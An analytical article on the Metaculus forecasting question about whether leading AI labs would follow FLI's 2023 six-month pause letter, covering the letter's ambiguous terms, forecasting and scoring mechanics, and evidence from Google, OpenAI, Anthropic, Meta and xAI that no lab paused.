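# The Metaculus question on whether AI labs would heed the 2023 six-month pause letter

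## What the letter asked for and what the question asked

The pause question was posted on Metaculus, a website where people give probabilities for future events and earn scores on the outcomes. It asked whether the leading AI labs would follow a March 2023 open letter and stop training their most powerful systems for six months, which they did not do.

### The letter

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. GPT-4 is a language model, a system that learns from a very large body of text to write, answer questions and produce code. At its release, it was the most capable language model available to the public. Two weeks later, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published the pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). FLI is a non-profit that has worked on large-scale risks from technology since 2014.

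The letter is dated 22 March but became public about a week later. Kahn (2023) reported it in *Fortune* on 29 March, in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. It later gathered more than 30,000 signatures. On 31 March, the Future of Life Institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the embargoed text had leaked onto social media and that some people had maliciously added false names before the institute's checks were ready. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was wrongly listed as a signatory.

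*FLI open letter* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) lists the best-known real signatories, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and later left it. Two heads of AI companies also signed, Connor Leahy of Conjecture and Emad Mostaque of Stability AI. FLI's staff wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several non-profits. The other signatories saw it only when FLI asked them to sign.

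FLI's main argument was that the labs were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their creators could understand or reliably control. It quoted OpenAI's earlier statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and replied, "That point is now." During the pause, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research and the use of products already on the market could continue. The FAQ cited as a precedent biologists' halt to recombinant DNA experiments before their 1975 conference at Asilomar, where they agreed on rules for resuming the work.

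The request itself takes up three sentences. It breaks into six parts, each of which someone could in principle check.

| Part | Wording in the letter | A test that fits the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Who | "all AI labs"; "all key actors" | Every lab able to train such a system stops |
| Start | "immediately" | Training stops within days of publication |
| Length | "at least 6 months" | No lab restarts before late September 2023 |
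| Object | "AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" | No lab trains a system above GPT-4's level |
| Manner | "public and verifiable" | Labs announce the halt and outsiders can confirm it |
| Fallback | governments "institute a moratorium" | States order a halt if the labs do not agree one quickly |

### What the wording left open

The hardest term is "more powerful", which FLI gave no measure for and its own staff paraphrased loosely. The FAQ describes a pause on models "larger than GPT-4", while Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, announced a pause on training "large models". Size is a different test from power. A language model's size usually means its number of parameters, the values that training sets, while its power is what it can do. A smaller model can be more powerful if its makers train it on more data or by better methods. DeepMind, Google's AI lab, had shown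 this in 2022, when its 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla outperformed its 280-billion-parameter Gopher.

In the FAQ, FLI addressed the objection that nobody knows what "more powerful than GPT-4" means. It replied that most researchers regard the total computation in a training run (the months-long process that produces a model from data) as a good proxy for power, so a pause "could, for example, apply to training runs exceeding some threshold". FLI named no threshold, and it would have struggled to set one at GPT-4's level because OpenAI had disclosed neither the model's size nor the computation used to train it.

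Computation has one practical advantage as a test, because a lab knows roughly how much it will use before a run begins but can measure a model's abilities only once the model exists. But labs could also get around a limit on computation. In the discussion *FLI open letter* on LessWrong, a forum where many people concerned with AI risk write, one commenter predicted that labs under such a limit would turn to research on getting more capability out of the same computation. A lab that succeeded would break a pause defined by power while still complying with one defined by computation. A question writer also could not simply adopt the FAQ's reading, because the FAQ opens with a disclaimer that it does not necessarily reflect the signatories' views.

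The word "all" is almost as ambiguous. Greg Colbourn, commenting under Stein-Perlman's post, took it to include labs in China and pointed to the plural "governments". In its FAQ, FLI refers much more narrowly to "a very small pool of actors who possess this capability". A LessWrong commenter argued that OpenAI was clearly ahead, so a ceiling at GPT-4's level would stop only OpenAI and let everyone else catch up. Another reader doubted that OpenAI had a clear lead over Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models. The dispute matters for forecasting as much as for policy, because a lab still below GPT-4's level could train at full speed for months without breaking the letter's terms. Counting such labs as having paused would make compliance look far wider than it was.

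Neither the letter nor the FAQ describes who would verify a pause or what they would look at. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models of their time, spend months between training runs of their largest models testing the finished model and preparing the next. An outsider would therefore find it hard to tell a lab that had paused from one that was between runs. The word "public" helps because it suggests that a lab has to declare its halt, and a reader can find a declaration.

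The six-month period raises fewer problems. It ended on 22 September 2023 if counted from the date on the letter, or on 29 September if counted from its publication. Some LessWrong readers first thought the letter asked for only six months, until one pointed out the words "at least", which leave room for an indefinite halt. A question with a fixed end date can test only whether labs paused for the minimum. It would also have to leave out the safety protocols or treat them separately, because labs might pause for six months without agreeing on any.

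The letter's fallback, a call for government action, is easier to forecast by itself, and users of Manifold, a prediction market that runs mainly on play money, did so. Manifold's *Will the US government commit to legal restrictions on large AI training runs* had a deadline of 1 January 2025 and resolved No. It makes sense to separate government action from a voluntary pause, because a law restricting training would not have shown that any lab had paused of its own accord.

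### How a Metaculus question works

Turning a request like FLI's into a forecast question is largely a matter of drafting. Metaculus staff write many of the site's questions, but any logged-in user can propose one, according to the site's *FAQ*. Moderators choose among the proposals and edit them. The author can change a question while it is a draft or awaiting review, and moderators can still change it in the "upcoming" stage, when the public can see it but can't yet forecast. Once forecasting begins, only administrators can edit the question, and they try hard to avoid changing its terms.

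The main part of the text is the resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide whether the question resolves as Yes or No. Metaculus' standard is that readers should be able to agree, before and after the event, whether the outcome satisfies them. Its FAQ also defines some stock phrases. "Before June 30" means before midnight UTC at the start of that day. A "credible source" may be a journalistic or academic article, or information from an organization with specific knowledge of the matter, provided its correctness is not significantly disputed. Unsourced posts on blogs or social media generally do not count.

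Once a question opens, users enter probabilities, which Metaculus combines into the community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Without the weights, the median of 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 60% is 3%, so the one high forecast has little effect. Metaculus does not call itself a prediction market because no one buys or sells anything.

An administrator resolves the question as Yes or No, or as Ambiguous if the criteria turn out to be underspecified. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* reserve that decision for administrators and exclude the question's author. Forecasters then receive scores. The scoring rule has to reward honesty, and a "proper" rule does so because a forecaster does best, on average, by reporting what she believes. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* points out that the obvious rule, which scores a forecaster by the probability she gave to what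 happened, rewards overstating her confidence instead. If she believes an event is 80% likely and says 80%, she can expect 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, but if she says 100% she can expect 0.8.

Metaculus' guidelines normally reject any question that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless its importance justifies the effort. That all but rules out investigating what several secretive companies are running in their data centres, and it pushes a question writer towards relying on published announcements. But under the *Question Approval Checklist*, moderators check that a resolution does not depend on a person or group saying particular words, unless the terms are formal or well defined. "Pause" was neither, so a lab might say it would "slow down" or "hold off" on its next model, and an administrator would have to decide whether that counted. The checklist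 also warns against a headline that claims more or less than the criteria beneath it, which is an easy mistake when the headline refers to a famous letter and the criteria can capture only part of it.

### The pause question and its near neighbour

Searches have found neither the pause question's page nor a reliable copy, so its number, exact wording, resolution criteria and opening and closing dates remain unconfirmed. Those details could change how the question resolves, as two invented wordings show, each a defensible reading of the letter. The first resolves Yes if OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each announce a halt of at least six months. The second resolves Yes if no credible source reports that any of them began training a system more powerful than GPT-4 before October 2023. If the companies say nothing and no news leaks out, the first resolves No and the second Yes, so a probability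 that "the labs will pause" is hard to interpret without knowing the criteria.

Metaculus question 15659, *At the end of May 2023, will these individuals' signature be in* the FLI letter, is easy to mistake for the pause question. It covered five executives: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. It resolved No for each of them on 31 May 2023. It was more clearly drafted than the pause question, since anyone could check the list of signatories, although the list had some false entries. But it measured endorsement, which is a poor guide to what a company trains. Musk signed the letter, yet Nevada business records quoted under Stein-Perlman's post show that he had incorporated a new AI company, X.AI, on 9 March. A lab could also have stopped training without its chief executive signing the letter.

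Metaculus is linked to the letter through Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, who co-founded both Metaculus and FLI. In an interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast *AXRP*, Aguirre recalled starting them at the same time and partly for the same reason, which was that people who hope to steer the future need some idea of what is likely to happen and who is good at predicting it. He was by then FLI's executive director, and said the institute still wanted a pause. In 2023 the two organisations brought professional forecasters and subject experts together for a two-day workshop on policies to reduce AI risk, and Metaculus published an account of it.

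Aguirre, a co-founder of Metaculus, had a stake in the request that its users were forecasting, and readers of the question should know that. This overlap does not show that he wrote, edited or resolved the pause question. He would also have had trouble moving the community prediction, because it is a median over many users and one forecast barely changes it. One person could more easily influence the wording and the final ruling, since a few moderators and administrators handle both. Metaculus asks users who discuss how a question should resolve to report conflicts of interest.

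It is also unclear whether a high or a low forecast would have served FLI better. A high forecast might have suggested that the campaign was making progress. A low one, followed by a No resolution, supported the letter's other demand, that governments should act if the labs would not. Aguirre told Filan that Metaculus had been of "surprisingly little" use to FLI. In his experience, it hardly ever matters whether a forecast is 70% or 80%, and most of the value comes from first defining an event so exactly that everyone agrees what it is.

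## Forecasting whether the labs would pause

The pause question's page and community prediction are missing, but people forecast several similar events in the spring of 2023 and often gave their reasons. Their forecasts and arguments make it possible to estimate how likely a pause looked before anyone knew the outcome.

### Forecasts from the same months

On question 15659, about the five executives' signatures, Metaculus counted 38 forecasters and gave the community prediction a baseline score of 82.5. On a yes-or-no question, the baseline score is zero for an uninformed forecast of 50% and 100 for a perfect forecast. A constant forecast of about 11% for each signature would have scored 82.5. The crowd may have been more confident than that, because Metaculus averages scores over the whole time a question is open and counts any stretch before the first forecast as zero. A forecast of 3%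 that stood for only the last 86% of the period would have received the same score.

Manifold's *Will OpenAI or DeepMind make a public announcement* required much less than the letter did. It would have resolved Yes if either company had said publicly, before the end of June 2023, that it meant to slow or delay some of its research for safety reasons. Some traders argued that OpenAI already qualified because it tested finished models for months before releasing them. Others replied that delaying a release is not the same as delaying research. The market's creator asked for a qualifying statement, but nobody linked to one, and the market resolved No on 25 August. If neither company would announce even a partial delay in the three months after the letter, a full halt by every leading lab was very unlikely.

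That spring, Metaculus and FLI held a workshop where participants forecast whether labs would agree to hold back. According to Metaculus, the median forecast was 50% that three of the largest labs would issue a joint statement before 2027 committing to constrain the development or deployment of AI capabilities. That deadline was about 44 months away. If the chance per month were constant, the probability of a statement within the first six months would be 1 − 0.5^(6/44), or about 9%. This is too high for the pause question, because a promise to constrain deployment alone would have satisfied the workshop's wording. The participants also gave around a 25% chance that Altman would publicly oppose racing by 2025, and the same chance that Hassabis would.

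These forecasts are fragile. About 20 people attended the workshop, an average of five or six answered each question, and Metaculus warned that the forecasts had "low to moderate resilience", meaning that new information could easily move them. The participants' account of how a pause might come about is more informative. One of the workshop's four scenarios for 2030, "The Pause Perdures", describes a world that has chosen to stop at about the level of a GPT-5. In its story, terrorists use a language model in 2026 to blackmail politicians in several countries, and the scandal prompts the United States to lead a treaty banning the largest training runs. So even a group convened with FLI, when asked to imagine a lasting pause, had governments impose it after a disaster.

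*Mantic Monday 4/24/23* (2023), a forecasting column on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reported two checks of Metaculus's accuracy. Both used the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% earns 0.25. Vasco Grilo found that Metaculus scored 0.160 on questions about AI, while a simple rule based on how earlier questions had turned out scored 0.248. Nikos Bosse compared 64 questions that appeared on both Metaculus and Manifold and found mean scores of 0.084 for Metaculus and 0.107 for Manifold, with Metaculus ahead on 48 questions. He did not adjust for the larger number of people forecasting on Metaculus. Grilo's result matters more here because the simple rule did barely better on AI questions than always forecasting 50%, so a forecaster in April 2023 could not rely on past questions and had to consider the particular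 labs and their incentives.

### Why a pause looked unlikely

Competition was the main obstacle to a pause. One trader in the Manifold market argued that a company that took safety seriously would gain nothing by slowing down, because less careful companies would carry on, and called this a "stag hunt". In that game, hunters do best if they all cooperate to catch a stag, but one who waits for it alone goes hungry, so anyone who doubts the others hunts a hare instead. A lab in a stag hunt would pause if it were confident that its rivals would too. A pause is less likely if the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does best by training whatever the others do. A public letter does little to change that, but it can help in a stag hunt by giving every lab the same terms and starting date.

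The news about Google supported the more pessimistic view. Another trader quoted a *New York Times* report that the company had called in its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, to respond to a rival chatbot, and had set up a "Green Lane" to speed up internal review of AI products. The same trader quoted a *Time* interview in which Hassabis urged his competitors to be more careful. A reply on Manifold suggested that DeepMind, and Hassabis in particular, wanted to slow down but Google did not. Google owned DeepMind, so Hassabis's caution did not mean the lab would pause.

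FLI also could not penalise a lab that kept training or compensate one that stopped. Nor was there any way to verify a pause, as Fortune noted on the day the letter became public. This was especially damaging if the labs were in a stag hunt, where each needs some assurance that the others will stop before it will stop itself.

The heads of the largest labs gave no sign that they would pause. None of the five executives signed the letter, as someone willing to halt their company's most important project for six months presumably would have. Some people inside the labs were more sympathetic. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, supported the letter, but she did not have the authority to pause the company's work. One Manifold trader noted that OpenAI gave journalists no comment on the proposed moratorium and then published a safety policy that did not mention the risk of human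 extinction. The trader conceded that a "no comment" is hard to interpret, but thought a company planning to slow down would probably have acted differently.

On a strict reading, the labs also had only days to decide, because a six-month halt that ends in late September has to begin in late March. On a looser reading, a halt that began in May or June might have counted. Under either reading, a forecaster should have lowered her estimate with each week that passed without an announcement, with most of the drop in April.

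The letter's organisers did not count on success either, according to one of them, Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who was then FLI's president. He told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, "I was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause." He said his main aim had been to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down, because many feared being branded as scaremongers. By the time of the interview, in September 2023, the labs had already ignored the request, so he had an obvious reason to judge the letter by something other than a pause. His remark fits the letter's fallback call for government action, but it adds only a little to the case for a low forecast, and forecasters in April did not have it.

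### What favoured a pause

OpenAI had itself said, in a statement the letter quoted, that leading developers might one day need to agree to slow the growth of computation used to create new models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, cited such statements against critics who called coordination impossible even in theory, since the leading company expected to need it. But OpenAI had named no date or event that would trigger the limit, and slower growth would still allow each new model to use more computation than the last. To agree with FLI, OpenAI would have had to accept both that the time had come and that a full stop was the right response.

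Public opinion was strongly on FLI's side. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults on 3 April about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and 69% supported it while 13% opposed it. YouGov told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause, citing "profound risks to society and humanity", and gave no argument against one. That probably raised support, though the 56-point lead is large enough to remain after a sizable correction. The bigger problem is that public support would most likely have had to work through government to affect the labs within six months, and the workshop's participants saw little chance of quick government action. They gave a 10% chance of US limits on training computation by 2025, or 30% if a moderate AI catastrophe came first.

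One argument for Yes is that a six-month pause would have set the labs back very little. Mowshowitz thought it would have stopped the training of GPT-5, if OpenAI had even begun, and perhaps of similar systems at Google and Anthropic. The companies could have gone on collecting data, refining their existing models and building products on them. OpenAI could have used the idle computing power for GPT-4, then trained its successor six months later using methods improved over nearly six months. He doubted that OpenAI would lose its lead. He valued a pause almost entirely because it would show that labs could coordinate, since often the biggest barrier to cooperation is that nobody expects anyone else to cooperate.

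If he was right, a small push might have been enough. But a company also has little reason to bother with a pause that barely affects progress unless it wants to set a precedent, and the precedent may be what it most wants to avoid. A lab that stopped publicly would be conceding that its next model might be dangerous and that outsiders were entitled to check. It would also have to decide when to restart, because the letter had asked for "at least" six months. The economist Tyler Cowen, who opposed the pause, treated any temporary pause as equivalent to a permanent one, according to Mowshowitz's summary. The progress lost in six months was therefore a poor guide to what the labs thought they would be giving up.

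Support for a six-month pause was also weaker than the signatures suggested. In *Pause For Thought*, an account of a later debate on pausing AI, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that the debate's organisers could not find one participant to argue for a plain six-month pause. He thought the letter was a compromise that people signed to show support for various other positions. A lab that refused would have disappointed many signatories, but it would not have faced a movement committed to the letter's exact terms.

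### Arriving at a number

The letter called for every key actor to stop, so a forecaster has to estimate the joint probability of several decisions. If she gave OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each a 10% chance of halting for six months, and the three decided independently, the chance of all three halting would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If one halt guaranteed the others, it would be 10%. The labs watched each other closely, so the probability lay somewhere between. She might give a second lab a 40% chance of following the first, and the third a 60% chance of then joining them, which gives 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 2.4%. These inputs are guesses, but only quite optimistic ones give a result above 5%. For a question that required all three labs to announce a halt, anything from 1% to 5% would have been a sensible forecast in early April.

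A question that resolved Yes unless someone reported a new training run would have needed a much higher forecast. According to *Pause For Thought*, most people thought the companies needed more than six months of preliminary work before training their next big model anyway. If so, the labs might do nothing the letter forbade even if they ignored it. Altman's remark in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5 would have raised such a forecast further, but it should hardly have changed a forecast about a deliberate pause. *Mantic Monday 4/24/23* described a Manifold market that dropped after the remark, but interpreted the price as a sign that traders did not expect a very long break.

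### What a forecaster stood to gain or lose

Metaculus ranked its users by a points system until late 2023, when it moved to baseline and peer scores. The page for question 15659 shows that it has applied the new scores to older questions too. Metaculus builds the baseline score from the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. For a yes-or-no question, the formula comes to

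baseline score = 100 × (1 + log₂ p),

where p is that probability. A forecaster who put a pause at 1% gave 99% to No, so p is 0.99 if the answer is No and 0.01 if it is Yes. The table applies the formula to forecasts that stay the same for as long as the question is open.

| Forecast that the labs will pause | Score if No | Score if Yes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 84.8 | −232 |
| 5% | 92.6 | −332 |
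| 1% | 98.6 | −564 |
| 0.1% | 99.9 | −897 |

The answer was No. Six months after the letter, work on advanced AI was "still charging ahead", according to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023). Someone who had forecast 1% throughout would have scored about 14 points more than someone who had forecast 10%. If the labs had paused, the 1% forecast would have scored 332 points less than the 10% forecast. The two forecasts have equal expected scores when the real chance of a pause is about 4%, because gaining 14 points 96% of the time roughly balances losing 332 points 4% of the time. A forecaster who believed the chance was 6% should therefore have expected a higher score from forecasting 10% than 1%, and the highest score from forecasting 6%.

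Timing also affects the score. On a question open for six months, a user who said 10% for the first month and 1% for the other five would earn about 96.3. A user who waited until the last month and then said 1% might have understood the labs just as well but would earn only 16.4, because the five months without a forecast count as zero.

A single No is even weaker evidence about who judged the odds correctly. A forecaster who said 1% gave No a probability of 0.99, and one who said 10% gave it 0.90, so the outcome favours the first over the second by 1.1 to 1. An observer who began with no opinion about which of them was better calibrated should now be about 52% confident in the first. A Yes would have favoured the second by 10 to 1. It would take 32 independent questions, all with the same two forecasts and all ending in No, to favour the first by 20 to 1. Questions about AI labs slowing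 down would not quickly provide that many independent results, because the same competition pushes all the answers towards No.

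## Deciding whether a pause had happened

The pause question's page is missing, and with it the administrator's ruling and the date of that ruling. The nearest official result comes from a later, related Metaculus question by jleibowich and will_aldred (2023), which resolved No for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 13 January 2025. That question opened on 30 September 2023, a day after the letter's six months had ended even counting from its publication, so its result doesn't show whether a pause happened during those months. For most readings of the letter, the public record is enough to decide that.

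For each lab, a resolver has to check whether it announced a pause between late March and late September 2023, and whether it was training a system more powerful than GPT-4 in that time. The first is much easier to check. A halt at a leading lab would have been among the biggest technology stories of the year, so if nobody reported one, there almost certainly wasn't one. A lack of reports about a training run is much weaker evidence that none was under way, because companies seldom disclose when a run starts. The resolver doesn't need a full answer for every lab, because FLI had asked all of them to stop and a single lab that carried on is enough for a No.

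### Google and the smaller contenders

Google openly continued training. At its developer conference on 10 May 2023, six weeks after the letter came out, Pichai said that Google's next large model, Gemini, was still in training. AIwire (2023) reported his remark that Gemini was already showing "impressive multimodal capabilities not seen in prior models", meaning that it could work with more than text. Google's representatives would not tell the same reporter whether they were training it on the company's next generation of chips. Outsiders could therefore learn that Google was training Gemini, but not how much computation the training used.

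Evidence on whether Gemini was "more powerful than GPT-4" came later. Google announced the finished model on 6 December 2023 and reported that the largest version, Gemini Ultra, beat GPT-4 on 30 of 32 standard tests. A resolver ruling in September did not have these results, but she did have Pichai's description of Gemini as part of an effort to build more capable systems. Intention is arguably the right test for a training run in progress. A question about whether any lab *began* a training run during the six months would be harder to resolve, because Google may have started Gemini before the letter.

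Anthropic did not announce a pause either. It released Claude 2 in July 2023, and because the letter left its threshold undefined, it is hard to say whether the model crossed it. Anthropic reported a score of 71.2% on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, where OpenAI had reported 67% for GPT-4. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, Claude 2 scored 78.5% to GPT-4's 86.4%. Most people who compared the two models thought GPT-4 was stronger. Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, was Anthropic's first model with a good claim to beat GPT-4 across the board. Its training could have begun before or after the end of September 2023.

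On 19 September, days before the six months ended, Anthropic published a policy under which it would pause training if its models' abilities outpaced its safety measures. The company did not think this had happened, so a resolver should not count the policy as a pause, although a loosely worded question might have let someone argue that it was one.

Meta reported training its Llama 2 models between January and July 2023, a period that includes the letter's publication. It also acknowledged that the largest model was well behind GPT-4. Training Llama 2 was therefore compatible with the letter, and does not show whether Meta would have stopped training a stronger model.

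Musk's company was an unusual case because he had signed the letter. In April he talked of building a rival chatbot called "TruthGPT", and on 12 July he announced xAI, which he had incorporated before the letter appeared. Its first model, Grok, followed in early November. xAI said it had trained Grok for two months, and the model scored below GPT-4 on the tests the company published, so Musk could say that he had kept to the letter's terms.

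| Lab | Announced a pause by late September 2023 | Model in question | Beyond GPT-4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | No | Gemini, in training in May | Yes, by Google's later tests |
| OpenAI | No | An unreleased model, Arrakis | Unclear |
| Anthropic | No | Claude 2, released in July | Not overall |
| Meta | No | Llama 2, released in July | No |
| xAI | No | Grok, released in November | No |

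Journalists also concluded, less rigorously, that no pause had happened. The Guardian (2023) reported that the letter had "failed to secure a hiatus", and Gizmodo (2023) wrote that the "so-called pause was more like a firing gun", pointing to OpenAI's newer models and to the resources that Meta and Amazon were moving into AI. Much of this evidence concerns products and spending, which FLI had not asked anyone to stop. It is useful to a resolver mostly as indirect evidence that reporters who looked for a pause six months later did not find one.

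### OpenAI, which said it had nothing to pause

OpenAI is harder to judge, because for much of the six months it may not have been doing what the letter forbade. An early text of the letter had named "the currently-being-trained GPT-5" among the systems to halt. The researcher and podcaster Lex Fridman asked Altman about the letter at an MIT event on 13 April 2023. According to Gizmodo, Altman brought up the early text and said of training GPT-5, "We are not, and won't for some time," adding that the letter was "sort of silly" in this respect. The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* pointed out that an analysis by the bank Morgan Stanley conflicted with his denial. Outsiders had no way to tell which was right.

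Altman was more specific on 16 May, when Senator Josh Hawley asked him at a U.S. Senate hearing whether he would pause development for six months. According to the official transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Altman replied that OpenAI was not training "what will be GPT-5" and had no plans to do so in the next six months. Those six months would run to mid-November, well past the end of the pause the letter proposed. But he also said that "the frame of the letter is wrong". He wanted safety standards that a model would have to pass before training, "not a calendar-clock pause", and asked what the labs were supposed to do when the six months were up. He expected that OpenAI would at some point find something it did not understand and would need to stop, but he said this had not happened yet and he saw no reason not to train a new model.

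Read literally, the first half of that answer is close to what FLI wanted from OpenAI, but it does not describe a pause. To pause is to hold off from something one would otherwise be doing, and OpenAI had apparently not been about to train GPT-5. Altman told Hawley that the company had waited more than six months after training GPT-4 before releasing it, so the training had ended by mid-September 2022. Half a year had already passed since that run when FLI published its letter.

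The distinction also has practical consequences. A lab that pauses at others' request accepts a limit, which its rivals can consider when deciding what to do. Altman accepted no such limit, and a company with "no plans" can make plans the following week. When OpenAI did halt some of its training for two weeks in 2026, it announced that it had done so, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported.

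OpenAI also had plenty of reasons to wait that had nothing to do with FLI. At the MIT event, Altman predicted "the end of the era" of ever larger models and said that OpenAI would improve its models in other ways, according to BigDATAwire's *Sam Altman Debunks GPT-5 Rumors, Shifts Focus to Improving Existing Models* (2023). At the Senate hearing he mentioned in passing that OpenAI was "so short on GPUs", the chips that train and run models, that it would rather people used its products less. His answer surprised Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University who had signed the letter and testified beside him. In *What if GPT-5 didn't meet expectations?*, Marcus doubted that money was the obstacle, since OpenAI had just raised $10 billion and could have afforded even a $500 million run. He suggested that GPT-5 might cost too much to train or operate, or that it might disappoint. These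 explanations are guesses from outside, however, and the letter could have made an existing delay a little easier to accept.

### When the next run began

Later reporting on an OpenAI model called Arrakis complicates Altman's account without clearly contradicting it. The two main reports disagree about the model's dates. Victor and Holmes, in *OpenAI Dropped Work on New ‘Arrakis’ AI Model in Rare Setback* (*The Information*), wrote that engineers began work on it in late 2022, around the time ChatGPT became popular, and that OpenAI had scrapped the launch by the middle of 2023. They said it was meant to run the chatbot more cheaply. Seetharaman (2024), in *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* (*The Wall Street Journal*), placed an Arrakis training run in mid-2023 and described it as a test of a new design for Orion, the project meant to produce GPT-5. The run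 went slowly, which suggested that a full-sized one would be very slow and expensive.

The difference matters for resolving the question. On the first account, OpenAI was working on a cheaper model when the letter appeared, and FLI was not trying to stop work on cheaper models. On the second, OpenAI began an experiment towards GPT-5 within a few months of the letter, and perhaps within weeks of Altman's testimony. Both accounts could be partly right if OpenAI used one codename for successive projects. Neither establishes that Arrakis was, or would have been, more powerful than GPT-4, so it remains only a possible breach of the letter's terms.

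OpenAI first confirmed a new flagship run on 28 May 2024 (the date is from Axios' *OpenAI adds new safety committee as it begins training next big model*, 2024). In announcing a safety committee, OpenAI (2024) wrote that it had "recently begun training its next frontier model". "Recently" is vague, but it would be a strange word for a run that had started before the end of September 2023, eight months earlier. OpenAI most likely trained at least one experimental model during the six months and started its next full-scale frontier run well after they ended.

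In the 2023 reports, "GPT-5" meant OpenAI's plan for its next big model, but the company later gave that name to a different model. It released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, which Altman described as the last model the company would build by its old method of scaling up, Fortune (2025) reported. The product called GPT-5 arrived on 7 August 2025, more than 22 months after the letter's period ended. Altman's sentence about "what will be GPT-5" would still have been true if OpenAI had trained Orion throughout the summer of 2023, because Orion did not become GPT-5. There is no evidence that he chose his words with this in mind. However, a forecasting question that names an unreleased product gives the company some control over the answer, because the company decides which model gets the name.

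The table applies four possible conditions to OpenAI alone.

| Condition for a Yes | OpenAI's result |
|---|---|
| It announces a pause in response to the letter | No |
| It states publicly that it is not training GPT-5 and has no plans to for six months | Yes, from 16 May 2023 |
| No credible source reports that it trained GPT-5 before October 2023 | Probably Yes |
| No credible source reports that it trained anything more powerful than GPT-4 before October 2023 | Yes at the time; open to dispute after the reports on Arrakis |

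Only the first condition tests whether OpenAI paused. The others would have counted having nothing ready to train as a pause, and the answer to the last could have changed between September 2023 and December 2024. A question about the leading labs as a group avoids some of these problems because Google's Gemini run settles it, but that run would not have helped settle a question about OpenAI alone.

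Even the signatories disagreed about how literally to take the request. Marcus told Hawley that he had taken the letter "spiritually, not literally" and would rather stop companies from releasing models to 100 million people without outside review. On that reading, OpenAI's training schedule hardly matters. This is a reasonable view of AI policy, but an administrator could not have used it to resolve the question.

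A question that required announcements should have resolved No, and an administrator who read the six months strictly could have resolved it in April.

### FLI's own verdict

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) acknowledged that no pause had happened. In FLI's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), Aguirre accused AI companies of "recklessly rushing" to build more powerful systems and of being unable or unwilling to say when or how they might slow down. Tegmark, who had not expected an immediate pause, told The Guardian that executives had kept going because they were locked in a "race to the bottom". After a year, Aguirre wrote in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that the companies "have not paused. If anything they have sped up". Both men were watching closely, so their statements are useful confirmation, but they were also campaigning for regulation, and portraying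 the companies as reckless helped their case. Google's statement about Gemini is better evidence because Google had no such motive.

Alongside that admission, FLI credited the letter in its six-month statement with having "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". It listed what had followed: a stricter draft of the European Union's AI law, hearings in Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and polls that showed public concern. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a signatory, said that he had backed the letter to make experts' fears known and to see how people would respond. He thought the results "mindblowing" by that standard. Marcus, in the same collection of statements, saw "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action", no new laws, and no major company that had committed to opening up its training data.

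The pause question cannot help settle that disagreement, because it was about what the labs did, and they could ignore the letter completely while everyone else talked about it. Testing FLI's claim would require estimating how much of the talk would have happened anyway. "Kicked off" is too strong, because a good deal of it probably would have. The European Commission had proposed its AI law in April 2021, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 were already drawing attention to the subject. But the letter did have some traceable effect. Fridman and Hawley both asked Altman about it, by name or by description, and his replies are OpenAI's clearest statements that spring about when it would train its next model.

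By March 2024, President Biden had ordered developers to share safety test results with the government, 28 countries had signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England, and the European Parliament had passed the AI Act. Aguirre welcomed all three but thought them far from enough. None of them imposed the moratorium that the letter had proposed as a fallback or stopped a training run.

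## How later pause questions were worded, and OpenAI's pauses of 2026

The letter's six months ended without a pause, and later forecasting questions required less than FLI had asked for. None of the questions compared here required every lab to stop, and none set a minimum length for a pause. They differ in who has to act, what has to stop, and for what reason. These differences hardly mattered until the summer of 2026, when OpenAI halted some of its training, which could count as a pause under one wording but not another.

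### What each question counted as a pause

jleibowich and will_aldred (2023), in *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models*, asked about OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic separately. Their question, Metaculus 18736, required a lab to pause a model before 2025 because it had detected dangerous capabilities. FLI wanted labs to stop before anyone found a danger, so a lab that had obeyed the letter exactly could still have counted as a No. The condition is closer to the pause policy that Anthropic published eleven days before the question opened. The phrase "pause any of their models" is looser, since it could cover a halt in training, a delayed release or the withdrawal of a product.

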